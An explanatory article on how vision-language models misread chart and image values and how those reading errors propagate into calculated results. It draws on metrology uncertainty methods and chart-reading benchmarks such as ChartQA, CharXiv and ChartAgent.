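# Error propagation when AI models read values from images and then calculate with them

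## How a misread value becomes a precise answer

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People give these models charts, scanned invoices, gauges and photographs, and often ask for a number that the image does not show directly, such as a growth rate, a total or a dose. In the reading step, the model turns the image into values, labels or text. In the calculation step, code, a formula or the model's own written arithmetic turns those values into a result. The reading error is the difference between the value the model reads and the value the image shows. Error propagation is the way reading errors become errors in the result.

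Suppose a chart shows a company's sales in two years as bars with no printed values. A model reads the bars as 48 and 52 and calculates the growth with one line of Python, 52/48 − 1, which prints as 8.333333%. The division is correct, but the model estimated both inputs by judging each bar's height against the axis, and either could easily be off by a unit. The code receives only the two integers, without that uncertainty, just as if someone had copied them from an audited ledger. (Some programming types store an uncertainty alongside a number, but ordinary code does not use them.) The six decimals don't reflect the chart's precision either, because Python's percent format prints six by default for any number. Reporting a result with more digits or more certainty than its inputs support is called false precision.

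Commercial products already run this chain. Doshi (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*, described a Google model that picks the raw data out of a dense table, writes Python to rescale them and draws a bar chart of the result. He wrote that this "replaces probabilistic guessing with verifiable execution". That is a fair description of the arithmetic, but running the code again can't verify the reading, because the code will give the same answer from the same wrong value every time. The same feature also lets the model crop and enlarge parts of an image, which should help with reading, and Google reported a gain of 5–10% on most vision benchmarks.

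### Misreading, wrong formula, wrong sum

When a model calculates growth between two bars showing 48 and 52, a wrong rate can have three causes. The model may misread the 52 as 54, and the code then prints 12.500000%. It may read both bars correctly but divide by the wrong one, (52 − 48)/52, which gives 7.692308%; picking the bar for the wrong year is the same kind of error. Or it may use the right values and formula but make an arithmetic error, which can happen when it works out the division in text. Doing the arithmetic in code practically eliminates this last error, but not the other two. A user who sees only the final figure cannot tell which error occurred.

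Estimates of how often each fault occurs vary considerably between studies. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images, attributes 67.0% of errors to perception, meaning inaccurate reading of the image. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes to perception 51.3% of the 308 wrong answers that a small open model gave to 1,000 questions from MathVista, a benchmark of visual maths problems. For *MathReal* (2025), a benchmark of maths problems in real scenes, researchers examined 100 failures from each of two stronger models. Misread text and figures together accounted for 40–50% of these failures and flawed reasoning for more than a third, while calculation errors were less frequent.

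Part of that spread comes from labelling. *Seeing with You* (2026) counts a mistake that follows from a misreading as a perception error, even if the reasoning also fails, and counts arithmetic slips as reasoning errors. Another rule would classify some cases differently. The figures are also shares of failures rather than failure rates, so an error type's share can rise even if those errors don't become more frequent. In *ThinkWise* (2026), which sorted 200 failures from each model, a new training method cut the share of perception errors by 8.4% and raised the share of calculation errors by 8.5%. Slips in logic and arithmetic made up more of the total because the failures included fewer misreadings and less fruitless long reasoning, not because the models had become worse at arithmetic.

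A cleaner test is to replace the image with a correct description and see whether the model then succeeds. In *Lost in Perception*, Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) gave five models physics and geometry problems, first with the diagram and then with a human-written caption in its place. Average accuracy rose from 46.9% to 73.2% on Geometry3K, a set of school geometry problems, but only from 32.1% to 32.4% on competition problems from OlympiadBench. So reading held the models back mostly where the mathematics was easy. Growth rates and totals are also easy mathematics, which suggests that errors in them are likely to come from reading. The models differed a lot, however. With the caption, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61% of the physics problems it had failed with the diagram, while Llama 4 Maverick solved only 7% of those it had failed. All five models are now old. In a parallel test,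 captions written by models had to cover the governing principles as well as the values. If the human captions did too, some of the gain came from help with choosing the formula.

A wrong answer can contain several faults, and Jaiswal and colleagues also looked at which ones followed a misreading. In physics, when a model had misread a value, the fault that followed was a calculation error in 40.8% of cases and a wrong principle in 36.1%. They interpreted this as perception errors spreading down the chain of reasoning. But the split was almost identical when the model had misdescribed the scene instead (40.4% and 36.5%), so the numbers are equally consistent with physics problems producing these faults in these proportions regardless of any misreading.

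### Errors that average out and errors that do not

The standard text on error propagation in measurement science is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) publishes it as JCGM 100, and JCGM (2023) still lists it as the part of its guide that covers the propagation of uncertainty. The text deals mainly with physical measurement, but its list of sources of uncertainty includes the limited resolution of instruments and personal bias in reading analogue ones. Reading a bar's value off a chart axis is much the same task as reading an analogue instrument.

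The guide's basic quantity is the standard uncertainty, the doubt about a value expressed as a standard deviation. It can come from repeated readings or from judgement. If we know only that the top of a bar lies within about 1.7 units of the reading, and every position in that range is equally likely, the standard uncertainty is 1.7/√3, or about 1. We assume that both bars in the sales chart have a standard uncertainty of 1.

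Random error varies between repeated readings, and averaging them reduces it. The mean of n independent readings has the standard uncertainty of a single reading divided by √n, so averaging nine readings of each bar would reduce a standard uncertainty of 1 to a third. Systematic error is the same in every reading, so averaging doesn't reduce it. For example, if the model takes the axis to start slightly lower than it does, it reads every bar too low each time. Getting 52 from the same model nine times shows that the random error is small, but doesn't show how large the systematic error is. JCGM points out that an unrecognised systematic effect cannot be included in the stated uncertainty, though it still contributes to the error.

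Random error in one measurement can also become systematic error in another that uses the first result as an input, which the guide mentions as a difficulty with the terms. This happens often when data is extracted from charts. If a model transcribes a chart into a table once and happens to read a bar as 47 instead of 48, the error is random. But every growth rate, average and ranking later calculated from that value shares the error, and averaging those results won't remove it.

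Misreading a printed number can produce a much larger error than misjudging the height of a bar. A model that misjudges a bar gets a nearby value, such as 51 or 53, but one that misreads a printed 52 may return 82, 25 or, if it inserts a decimal point, 5.2. With 82, the code prints 70.833333%, to the same six decimals as before. The size of the error depends on which digit is wrong and has no natural limit. In a seven-figure number, a wrong leading digit changes the value by a million or more. JCGM classes such mistakes as blunders and states that measures of uncertainty do not cover them. A proper review of the data will usually find the large ones, though small ones can pass for random variation, and an automatic pipeline may not include a review.

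### The propagation formula

Write the result y as a function of inputs x₁, x₂ and so on. Each input has a sensitivity coefficient c, the partial derivative of y with respect to that input, which is the change in y per unit of a small change in the input. The formula in JCGM 100 is then

u²(y) = Σᵢ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where u stands for a standard uncertainty and r for the correlation between two inputs' errors, which runs from −1 to 1. The product u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) r(xᵢ, xⱼ) is their covariance. For independent errors r is zero and the second sum drops out.

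In the sales chart y = b/a − 1, with a = 48 and b = 52. The coefficient for b is 1/48, or 0.0208. For a it is −52/48², or −0.0226. If the two reading errors are independent,

u(y) = √(0.0208² + 0.0226²) = 0.031

so the growth is 8.3% with a standard uncertainty of about 3.1 percentage points. Going two standard uncertainties either way, which covers roughly 95% of the possibilities if they follow a normal distribution, gives a range from 2.2% to 14.5%.

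Each bar's reading is uncertain by about 2% of its height, but the growth rate is uncertain by 37% of its own value because it depends on the difference between the bars. That difference is only 4 units, and the two reading errors together give it a standard uncertainty of 1.4 units. Any calculation that takes a small difference between two large readings will increase the relative uncertainty in the same way.

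Suppose instead that the errors have a common cause, such as a misplaced axis, and both readings are 1 unit too low. The true values are 49 and 53, and the true growth is 8.16%, so the answer is off by about 0.17 percentage points. This is the case r = 1 in the formula. The two coefficients have opposite signs, so the covariance term is negative and cancels nearly all of the other terms. Intermediate cases arise when the two bars share only part of the error.

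| Correlation between the two reading errors | Standard uncertainty of the growth rate | Probability that growth exceeds 5% (normal approximation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 points | 86% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 points | 94% |
| 0.9 | 1.0 point | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.17 points | practically 100% |

The same two readings, with the same uncertainty on each, can support different conclusions depending on how their errors are correlated, which the output doesn't show. Correlation reduces the uncertainty of differences and ratios but increases that of sums. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors that a laboratory calibrates against one standard resistor with an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm and then connects in series. Treating the ten errors as independent gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms for the total. The correct figure is 1 ohm, because if the standard is off, all ten are off in the same direction.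 The same thing happens when a model misreads a chart's axis and then adds up the values of ten bars.

The guide's remedy is to treat the common cause as a separate input. For a chart, each value is written as an axis offset plus a scale factor times a height in pixels. The heights then have independent errors, while the offset and scale are single inputs shared by all the values, each with its own uncertainty, so the covariance between values doesn't need to be estimated separately. This method requires a record of the offset and scale, which a model omits if it returns only "48, 52".

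### Where the formula fails

The formula is first-order, so it treats the calculation as a straight line near the values read. This is accurate enough for bars of 48 and 52 with an uncertainty of 1, but not for bars of 3 and 7 with the same uncertainty. Growth in the second case is 133%, and the formula gives a standard uncertainty of 85 points and a range from −36% to 303%. But if the base is really 1.5 instead of 3, growth is much higher, while an equal error in the other direction lowers it far less. If the reading errors are normally distributed, the middle 95% of possible growth rates runs from about 27% to about 570%, and the chance of an actual decline is well under 1%, even though the formula's range includes declines of up to 36%.

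The formula can also return an uncertainty of zero when the result is uncertain. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the International Organization of Legal Metrology's edition of the JCGM 101 supplement, works through an example from the calibration of microwave power meters in which the result is the sum of two squares, x₁² + x₂². Both inputs have a best estimate of zero and a standard uncertainty of 0.005. The slope of a square is zero at that point, so both sensitivity coefficients are zero and the formula returns an uncertainty of zero, although the correct standard uncertainty is 0.00005. Adding higher-order terms gives the correct figure, but the usual symmetric range around the estimate then implies a 50% chance that the sum of squares is negative, which is impossible. The error is smaller further from zero. With x₁ at 0.05, the first-order answer is within half a percent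 of the correct one. Software tests that use only ordinary values would therefore pass, and the failure would appear only later, on small values.

JCGM 101 offers a Monte Carlo method instead, and it is simple enough to state in full:

1. Assign each input a probability distribution, or a joint distribution if their errors are correlated.
2. Draw one value for every input at random, and run the calculation on that set of values.
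3. Repeat this many times. The supplement's power-meter example uses a million trials.
4. Take the mean of the results as the estimate and their standard deviation as its standard uncertainty.
5. Sort the results, and read off a range that contains 95% of them.

Monte Carlo simulation needs no derivatives, and the calculation can be a long program rather than a formula. The accuracy of the mean improves with the square root of the number of trials. For the sales chart, with independent normal errors, the simulated growth rate has a mean of 8.38% and a standard deviation of 3.08 percentage points, so the first-order formula was adequate here. The mean is slightly above 8.33% because reading the base too low raises the growth rate by a little more than reading it too high by the same amount lowers it.

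The method cannot supply the distributions. A million draws from a bell curve around 52 will never produce an 82. An analyst can add the possible misreading by hand, for example as a 5% chance that the true second value is 82 and the model misread the 8 as a 5. The trials then form two clumps, a large one around 8% and a small one around 71%. The mean of all the trials is about 11.5% and the standard deviation is about 14 points, which describes neither clump. For errors of this kind, it is better to report the possible readings and the chance of each.

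### When the question is yes or no

Often the user wants a decision that depends on the growth rate, such as whether sales grew by more than 5%, rather than the rate itself. Code compares 0.0833 with 0.05 and returns "true". The estimate is 3.3 percentage points above the threshold, which is 1.09 standard uncertainties if the errors are independent. Under a normal approximation, the probability that growth exceeded 5% is about 86%, so there is about one chance in seven that "true" is wrong. The Monte Carlo method gives nearly the same probability, 86.5%, by counting the trials that come out above 5%.

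A growth rate of 8.333333% might have shown a careful reader that the result was not far above the threshold, but a comparison removes even that information. If the model had read the second bar as 50.5, the code would still have returned "true", although the odds that growth exceeded the threshold would have been only slightly better than even. At 50.3, it would have returned "false", with those odds only slightly worse than even. The first-order formula doesn't help with the comparison itself, because the output is constant on either side of the threshold and the sensitivity is therefore zero, as with the squares. One has to propagate the uncertainty to the growth rate first, then calculate how much of the distribution lies beyond the threshold. The 86% also assumes that the readings have no unnoticed systematic error.

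A model reads a printed value either correctly or incorrectly, and a total or ratio that uses ten such values is generally right only if all ten are. If a model reads each value correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For a hundred values it is 0.6%. To get all ten right 95% of the time, the model would need to read each one correctly about 99.5% of the time. Many benchmarks report accuracy per value, and some count near misses as correct. These scores therefore sound much better than the accuracy of the results that users calculate from the values.

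Whether the errors are independent matters here too, because correlated errors make a fully correct set more likely. If errors cluster because one scan in twenty is blurred and the rest are sharp, most sets of ten are entirely correct and a few contain many mistakes. In the extreme case, where each set is either all right or all wrong, the chance of a fully correct set is 95%, the same as for a single value.

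### What digits can convey

Rounding is the traditional guard against false precision. JCGM recommends giving an uncertainty to at most two significant digits and rounding the result to match, so the growth rate becomes 8.3% with a standard uncertainty of 3.1 points. This works because the uncertainty is stated beside the result. Without it, readers have to infer the precision from the digits, and they will take 8.3% to mean something between 8.25% and 8.35%. Rounding to 8% suggests half a point either way, which is still only about a sixth of the real standard uncertainty. Rounding to 10% suggests five points either way, but it also changes the answer. Each dropped digit makes the implied range ten times wider, so rounding alone cannot express an uncertainty of 3.1 points.

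The number of digits also can't show whether the errors are correlated, whether the range is asymmetric, or whether someone misread the axis. A growth rate of 70.833333% calculated from a wrong digit rounds to 71%, which looks no more precise than 8%.

Rounding too early also causes errors. Growth of 8.333333% a year comes to 123% over ten years, but rounding the rate to 8% first gives 116%. The guide therefore allows extra digits when later calculations will use the value. A program that follows this advice rounds only the number it displays and stores the unrounded value, so the next program receives 0.08333333333333326 with no estimate of its uncertainty.

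## Charts converted to tables and code

In chart question answering, a model answers a question about a chart from its image. Some questions only require a look-up, such as which bar is tallest, and others require a calculation, such as the growth between two bars. Researchers compare models on benchmarks such as ChartQA, which pairs real-world charts (1,509 in its test set) with questions written by people or generated from templates. ChartQAPro adds dashboards and infographics, and some of its questions are hypothetical or have no answer. CharXiv takes its charts from scientific papers.

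A language model can answer many questions about a chart without seeing it if it gets the data as a table. In DePlot, which Liu and colleagues published in 2023, a specialised vision-language model converts the chart to a table, and a general-purpose language model answers from the table. A person can also check the table against the chart. But the language model has no access to the image, so if the table has 50 where the bar shows 52, every answer that uses that bar relies on the wrong value.

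Converting a chart to a table can lose a lot of information. In *ChartAgent*, Kaur, Srishankar and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on ChartBench, a benchmark made up mostly of charts without printed values. GPT-4o answered 41.4% of the questions correctly from DePlot's tables and 54.5% from the chart images. Even on charts with printed values, it scored 70.1% from the tables and 94.3% from the images. DePlot is old, so these results apply to its tables and not to tables in general.

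DePlot does much better on simpler charts. Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026), in *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, scored its tables at 88.3 out of 100 on ChartQA but 23.1 on WB-ChartExtract, a new set of 1,000 charts they made from World Bank data. The new charts have seven times as many data points on average, and none has printed values, whereas many ChartQA charts have them, which lets a model copy the numbers instead of judging heights. The score measures how similar the extracted table is to the true one, with partial credit for close values, not the share of questions a model would get right. A table with 48 and 50 in place of 48 and 52 would score about 98.

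Other systems convert the chart to a program. Jia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ChartReasoner*, trained a model on about 110,000 synthetic charts to write the code that would redraw a chart in ECharts, a charting library. They then ran existing benchmark charts through this converter, had a language model reason from the code, and kept the examples whose final answer exactly matched the known one. They trained their final model on the resulting 140,000 examples. Checking the answer removes many bad conversions, but not all, because code with wrong values can still lead to the right answer. For example, if the code records bars of 48 and 52 as 48 and 50, the model can still correctly identify the taller bar.

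Jia and colleagues judged the conversion itself by whether the code ran and by how closely GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, rated the redrawn chart as resembling the original. A bar at 50 instead of 52 doesn't stop the code from running and barely changes the picture.

### Choosing between code and direct viewing

*Visual Programmability* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examines when a model should convert a chart to code. The title refers to whether code can keep the information needed to answer a particular question, which depends on the question as well as the chart. In one of the paper's examples, a chart with a logarithmic axis suits code if the question is how many lines it has, but not if the question is the value of one line at a given point.

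Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, was first trained to write code for every question, using the clean, regular charts of the ChartX benchmark. It then scored 71.6% on ChartX but only 18.4% on CharXiv. Before this training, it had scored 38.2% on CharXiv by reasoning in ordinary text.

One failure on CharXiv clearly shows error propagation. The model had to write Python code that redrew the chart, with all the data in one table, and then answer from that data. It misread the chart and put the wrong data into the code. Its reasoning was consistent with the code, but it answered 8 when the correct answer was 26. When the researchers ran the code, it produced a different chart from the original. The model reached its answer through written reasoning, but an interpreter working on the same data could not have recovered the correct answer either.

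The system they built to avoid such failures works as follows:

1. Annotators label each training question as suitable for code or for direct viewing.
2. The model starts its response with a marker for one of the two methods, then follows that method.
3. During training, the model produces several responses to each question, and a formula scores them.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

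The score is a weighted sum of four parts. The correct answer has a weight of 0.8 and the correct format 0.05. The paper calls the other two parts its dual reward. The decision reward, with a weight of 0.3, gives full credit for a correct answer by the labelled method, partial credit for a wrong answer by that method, and none for using the other method. The data-accuracy reward, with a weight of 0.15, applies only to code and compares the table in the code with the true data. Most of this reward depends on the values, which must be within 1% to count, so reading 52 as 50 earns no credit for that value.

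After training, the model used code for 76% of questions on ChartX and 10% on CharXiv. Its average accuracy over four benchmarks was 62.8%. Models with the same starting point scored 61.7% after reinforcement learning if they always used code, and 61.2% if they never did, so being able to choose the method helped only slightly. On CharXiv, the model that always used code reached 41.9%, only 2.4 points behind the one that could choose. Much of the collapse to 18.4% in the first experiment therefore seems to come from narrow training on clean charts, not just the use of code. Tang and colleagues put more weight on the method itself.

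The data-accuracy reward also allows table quality to be compared with answer quality. On ChartX, the model answered 85.6% of questions correctly when its table scored above 0.8, and 48.4% when it scored below 0.6. Some of this gap probably arises because easy-to-read charts also come with easier questions. Nearly half the answers from poor tables were still right, which is perhaps more surprising. Many questions use only one or two cells, or only the order of the values, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the rest of the table is correct.

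### Where the coordinates are lost

We can't tell from a wrong table which part of the model failed. In a typical vision-language model, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers called vectors, and a connecting layer passes them to a language model, which writes the text. The encoder may fail to capture a point's position, or the language model may fail to use it.

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called FUGU to separate these cases. It has 768 simple scatter plots, each containing 1 to 16 points. Every point in a plot has a different combination of shape and colour, and all points have whole-number coordinates on axes from 0 to 8. The 3,968 questions ask for the number of points, the position of one point, the distance between two, the highest or lowest point,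 or the mean position. The researchers studied three open models in detail: LLaMA-3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B. All three always counted correctly when a plot had one point, but never when it had 16.

When asked to list every point's coordinates, LLaMA was 91% accurate on the simplest plots and 20% accurate on the most crowded ones, while InternVL3 stayed close to perfect. The researchers then put the correct coordinates into the models' reasoning, and LLaMA and LLaVA improved substantially on the original questions. Making them list their own coordinates first helped much less and sometimes lowered their accuracy. Misread positions therefore caused many of these two models' wrong answers, though neither model was perfect even with correct coordinates.

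To find out where the positions went wrong, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a model's internal vectors. Probes on the vision encoder recovered the points' positions with 100% accuracy in all three models, so the correct coordinates were available there even when the model went on to write wrong ones. Inside the language model, probe accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA and never recovered, rose from layer to layer in LLaMA without reaching the encoder's level, and fell only slightly in InternVL3.

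The paper acknowledges that probes show only that a simple classifier can extract the information, not that the model uses it. A drop in probe accuracy may also mean that the language model stores the position in a more complicated form. Still, perfect probe accuracy on the encoder makes it unlikely that these models simply failed to detect the points.

Misread coordinates are only part of the problem. Tartaglini and colleagues found that giving models the correct coordinates generally made them worse at judging whether a correlation was above 0.5, assigning a point to a cluster, identifying the type of curve, and finding an outlier. The plots had 16 to 128 points. The models had never listed coordinates on their own for such questions, and may have relied on the overall shape of the plot, which is hard to see in a list of 128 pairs.

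This finding is evidence against a purely perceptual explanation and against the idea that converting a chart to a table always makes a question easier. But the models had to work from the list in text. A program with the same 128 pairs could calculate the correlation exactly, so the finding doesn't count against converting charts to tables that are then processed with code.

Training on 100,000 similar examples raised the three models' accuracy to between 78% and 86%, and the researchers suggested that the remaining errors reflect fundamental limits of the architecture. Their results for larger models don't fit that explanation very well. GPT-5 answered every question about a single point's position correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 99.6% correctly.

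A model can get a perfect score here despite fairly large reading errors. The points are at whole numbers and the models round their answers, so rounding removes any error smaller than half a unit, which is about 6% of the axis. On a sales chart with an axis from 0 to 60, an error of that size would be more than 3 units, enough to turn 52 into 49.

### Code that works on the image

In the systems so far, the code contains values that a model wrote down after looking at the chart. Code can also measure the image directly. ChartAgent, which Kaur and colleagues built on GPT-4o, does this with a set of tools. For a bar without a printed value, a typical run goes like this:

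1. GPT-4o identifies the chart type, the legend and the axes, and checks for printed values. If the chart has them, GPT-4o answers directly and the remaining steps fall away.
2. A tool finds the colour of the relevant series in the legend.
3. A segmentation model divides the image into regions, and a tool picks out the bar with the right colour and label.
4. Another tool uses optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of an image of text into machine-readable text, to read the numbers on the axis. It records the pixel position of each.
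5. Interpolation between those positions converts the top of the bar from pixels to axis units.
6. An arithmetic tool calculates the answer.

Many of the tools also return an annotated picture, for example with the selected bar outlined. If something looks wrong, GPT-4o can change the settings or try another tool, for up to 15 rounds.

Measuring pixels can be much more precise than judging by eye. Suppose the axis of the sales chart runs from 0 to 60 over 300 pixels, so one pixel is 0.2 units. If the top of each bar is uncertain by one pixel, the propagation formula gives an uncertainty of 0.6 percentage points in the growth rate, compared with 3.1 points when each reading is uncertain by one unit.

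The tools can also make errors. If OCR reads the 60 on the axis as 80, and the interpolation relies on that number and the zero, the two bars come out as 64 and 69.3. The total for the two years is then a third too high, but growth is still 8.3% because a scale error cancels in a ratio. ChartAgent's axis tool returns the axis numbers with their pixel positions, which are needed to treat such an error as a single shared input, but the system uses them only to produce one value.

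On ChartBench charts without printed values, ChartAgent scored 60.8%, compared with 36.2% for GPT-4o alone. Most of the gain came from certain chart types. Accuracy rose from 10% to 82% on horizontal stacked bars and from 32% to 94% on ring charts, but it didn't change on radar charts or three-dimensional bars. On ChartX charts without printed values, the score rose only from 39.4% to 44.2%. In a sample of 30 runs, GPT-4o flagged the tools' output as unsatisfactory in half, and recovered in about 70% of those.

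Kaur and colleagues also tried the same loop with only general tools, such as cropping and enlarging. On numeric questions about charts without printed values, this version got 20.5% right, compared with 19.5% for a version with no tools and 58.3% for the full ChartAgent. Enlarging an image makes small print easier to read, but these charts have no printed values to read.

Some newer models beat ChartAgent on the public benchmark without its tools. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.4% on ChartBench overall, against ChartAgent's 71.4%. The researchers suspected that the test questions were in o3's training data, because it sometimes reached the right answer after wrong steps, or gave decimals that a person could hardly read off the chart. They therefore wrote 125 new questions, with answers not available online, about charts from the web. On these, ChartAgent scored 85.2%, GPT-5 74.7% and o3 62.9%.

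The models ranked differently by average error on the new questions, with ChartAgent at 3.4%, o3 at 9.1% and GPT-5 at 24.1%. GPT-5 was within tolerance more often than o3, but evidently missed by much more when it was wrong. For a calculation that uses many readings, o3 might have been safer. But the test is small, and the team that built ChartAgent wrote it.

Google's Agentic Vision, released for Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026, gives the model a general version of this ability. Doshi described a loop in which the model makes a plan, writes and runs Python code to crop, rotate, annotate or analyse the image, then looks at the result before answering. The Decoder noted in *Google Deepmind gives Gemini 3 Flash the ability to actively explore images* that OpenAI's o3 had similar capabilities earlier. The reported gain of 5–10% is for vision benchmarks in general, and it is unclear from the announcement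 whether this means percentage points or a relative improvement. One early user, a company that checks building plans, reported 5% better accuracy when the model inspected high-resolution drawings piece by piece.

Whether running code replaces guessing, as Google claims, depends on what the code does. In one of Google's examples, Gemini counts the fingers on a hand by drawing a numbered box around each one. The model still has to identify the fingers, and the code only draws the boxes. If the model misses a finger, that finger gets no box and the count is wrong, though the boxes make the mistake easy for a person to spot.

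The same goes for the bar chart that Gemini draws from a table of results. Cropping may help it read the table, but any errors in the values it types into the code will carry over to the chart. Running code replaces an estimate only when the code itself finds the number, as when ChartAgent locates the top of a bar. Even then, someone or something has to choose the right bar and read the axis correctly. In January 2026, Gemini also needed an explicit prompt to use code for visual arithmetic, though it zoomed in on small details without one.

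### Taking the median of repeated readings

Repeating a reading is a less demanding way to improve it. Berkane and colleagues asked the same model to convert the same chart to a table up to 20 times, matched the rows and columns by their labels, and took the median of each cell. They stopped early if the medians had settled. When they ran TinyChart, a small model specialised in charts, 20 times on each of their World Bank charts, at least one table differed from the others for 99.4% of the charts, and the number of rows or columns changed for 49%.

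These are the table-similarity scores, out of 100, on the charts without printed values:

| Model | One extraction | Median of repeated extractions |
|---|---|---|
| DePlot | 23.1 | 24.6 |
| TinyChart | 28.6 | 29.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30.4 | 33.1 |
| Seed 1.6 Flash | 35.1 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 52.9 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.3 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.0 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.8 | not tested |

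Repeating the extraction helped every model it was tried on, but switching to a better model helped far more. A single extraction by Gemini 2.5 Pro scored twice as high as the median of repeated extractions by Seed 1.6 Flash. Llama 4 Scout improved because the repeats recovered data points that a single table had left out, even though its errors in the values rose slightly.

With Llama 4 Scout, taking the median of each cell gave 33.1, while taking the mean gave 30.5, practically the same as a single extraction. This difference is to be expected if some readings are badly wrong. For example, if eight readings of a bar are 52 and one is 82, the mean is 55.3 but the median is still 52.

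Neither removes a systematic error. If the model reads the bar as 50 every time, the median is also 50, and Berkane and colleagues warn that combining the tables can reinforce such a mistake. They also measured how much the readings of each cell disagreed, as a possible warning sign. Charts with more disagreement tended to have less accurate tables, but the rank correlation was only between −0.30 and −0.37, depending on how they summarised the cells. Disagreement might be enough to decide which charts a person should check first, but it isn't a probability of error, and a chart that the model misreads consistently would look safe because its readings would agree.

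The disagreement may also understate the model's uncertainty. Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and the researchers set it to zero on these charts because this gave the best scores. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most probable option, so a value that was almost as probable might never appear in the 20 tables.

Scores also varied widely by chart type. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.2 on grouped bars and 79.2 on area charts, where the filled regions overlap or are stacked. GPT-5.1 scored 67.9 and 29.5, respectively. In a stacked area chart, the value of an upper region is the difference between its two edges, so a small error in reading either edge can be large relative to that value.

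### Benchmark scores and the 5% tolerance

The largest model Tang and colleagues trained, with 32 billion parameters, answered 87.7% of questions correctly on ChartQA and 47.5% on CharXiv. Their 7-billion-parameter model got 86.4% and 44.3%. Jia and colleagues report that ChartReasoner came close to GPT-4o on ChartQAPro and another benchmark it had not trained on. These are small open models from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models could do at the end of 2026. The gap between ChartQA and CharXiv is more informative because the same model produced both scores.

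ChartQA also leaves little room to measure further improvement in chart reading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.2 in table similarity on ChartQA, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 87.7 and GPT-5.1 scored 84.8. TinyChart, which was trained on ChartQA charts, scored 95.2, but only 28.6 on the World Bank charts. Berkane and colleagues add that ChartQA's reference tables are often noisy, so some of the remaining errors may come from the benchmark.

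ChartQA and most similar benchmarks count a numeric answer as correct if it is within 5% of the reference value. This tolerance can hide errors that matter when the reading is used in a calculation, though it seems reasonable for someone reading a chart by eye. If a bar's true value is 52, any reading from 49.4 to 54.6 passes. A model that reads 50 is therefore marked correct, but the calculated growth from 48 is 4.2% instead of 8.3%.

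The error in growth can be larger when both bars are misread within tolerance. If a model reads 48 as 50.4 and 52 as 49.4, it calculates growth of −2.0%. Errors at the opposite limits give 19.7%. A model could therefore get a perfect score for reading these bars and still report a decline where sales rose.

A benchmark that asks for the growth rate would catch this, because 4.2% is only about half of 8.3%. To get the growth rate within 5% of its true value, assuming the 48 is exact, the model would have to read the second bar as between 51.8 and 52.2, a tolerance of about 0.4%, which is thirteen times stricter than the usual rule. A high score on look-up questions therefore doesn't imply a high score on questions that subtract one reading from another.

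The 5% tolerance is also uneven because it is a percentage of the value, not of the axis length. On an axis from 0 to 60, it allows an error of 2.6 units for a bar of 52 but only 0.15 for a bar of 3. On an axis from 1,000 to 1,010, it allows an error of about 50 units, so any point on the chart would pass. If the value is a year, an answer of 1950 would pass when the correct answer is 2020.

Kaur and colleagues recalculated ChartBench accuracy with other tolerances:

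| System | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartAgent | 40.2% | 59.8% | 67.8% | 71.4% | 76.6% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o | 39.2% | 42.1% | 46.5% | 54.5% | 57.8% | 63.5% |
| DePlot | 26.0% | 31.2% | 34.9% | 41.4% | 40.3% | 43.2% |

DePlot's accuracy falls slightly when the error tolerance is loosened from 5% to 10%. This is impossible if the answers are the same, so the 5% column probably comes from a different run or set of questions. Small differences between neighbouring columns therefore don't mean much, but the overall pattern is clear. Roughly one in six of ChartAgent's correct answers at 5% would fail at 1%. At 0.1%, ChartAgent is barely ahead of GPT-4o, presumably because few answers are that precise unless the chart prints the value.

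The 5% tolerance is not always enforced. Many papers let a language model decide whether an answer is close enough, and Kaur and colleagues found that GPT-4o often accepted larger errors. For the ten models they list, accuracy was about 3.5 to 6.5 percentage points higher when GPT-4o judged the answers than when an arithmetic check did.

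## Expert charts, engineering plots and gauges

People can read some charts far more precisely than others, so a single tolerance such as ChartQA's 5% is too strict for some charts and too loose for others. On a map of design wind speeds with widely spaced contour lines, an engineer may only be able to place the value between 140 and 150 mph. On a paediatric growth chart with a fine grid, a doctor can read a height to within half a centimetre. In *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026), the professional who wrote each question therefore set the acceptable range for its answer, and three other experts checked the range.

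Chartography has 100 tasks, each with one chart and a question of the kind its author answers at work. The charts include survival curves, candlestick charts of prices, wind roses, three-dimensional surfaces and Sankey diagrams, which show flows as bands of varying width. Of the answers, 51 have at least one range, 25 are exact numbers, and 24 are items or categories. If a question has several parts, a model must get all of them right.

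The researchers tested 18 models in 30 configurations, with some models run at two reasoning settings. Each configuration attempted every task 20 times without tools, so it could not crop the image or run code. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the answers with the experts' ranges, without seeing the charts. The best configuration, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, passed 45.0% of its 2,000 attempts in July 2026. The others scored between 9.0% and 39.5%.

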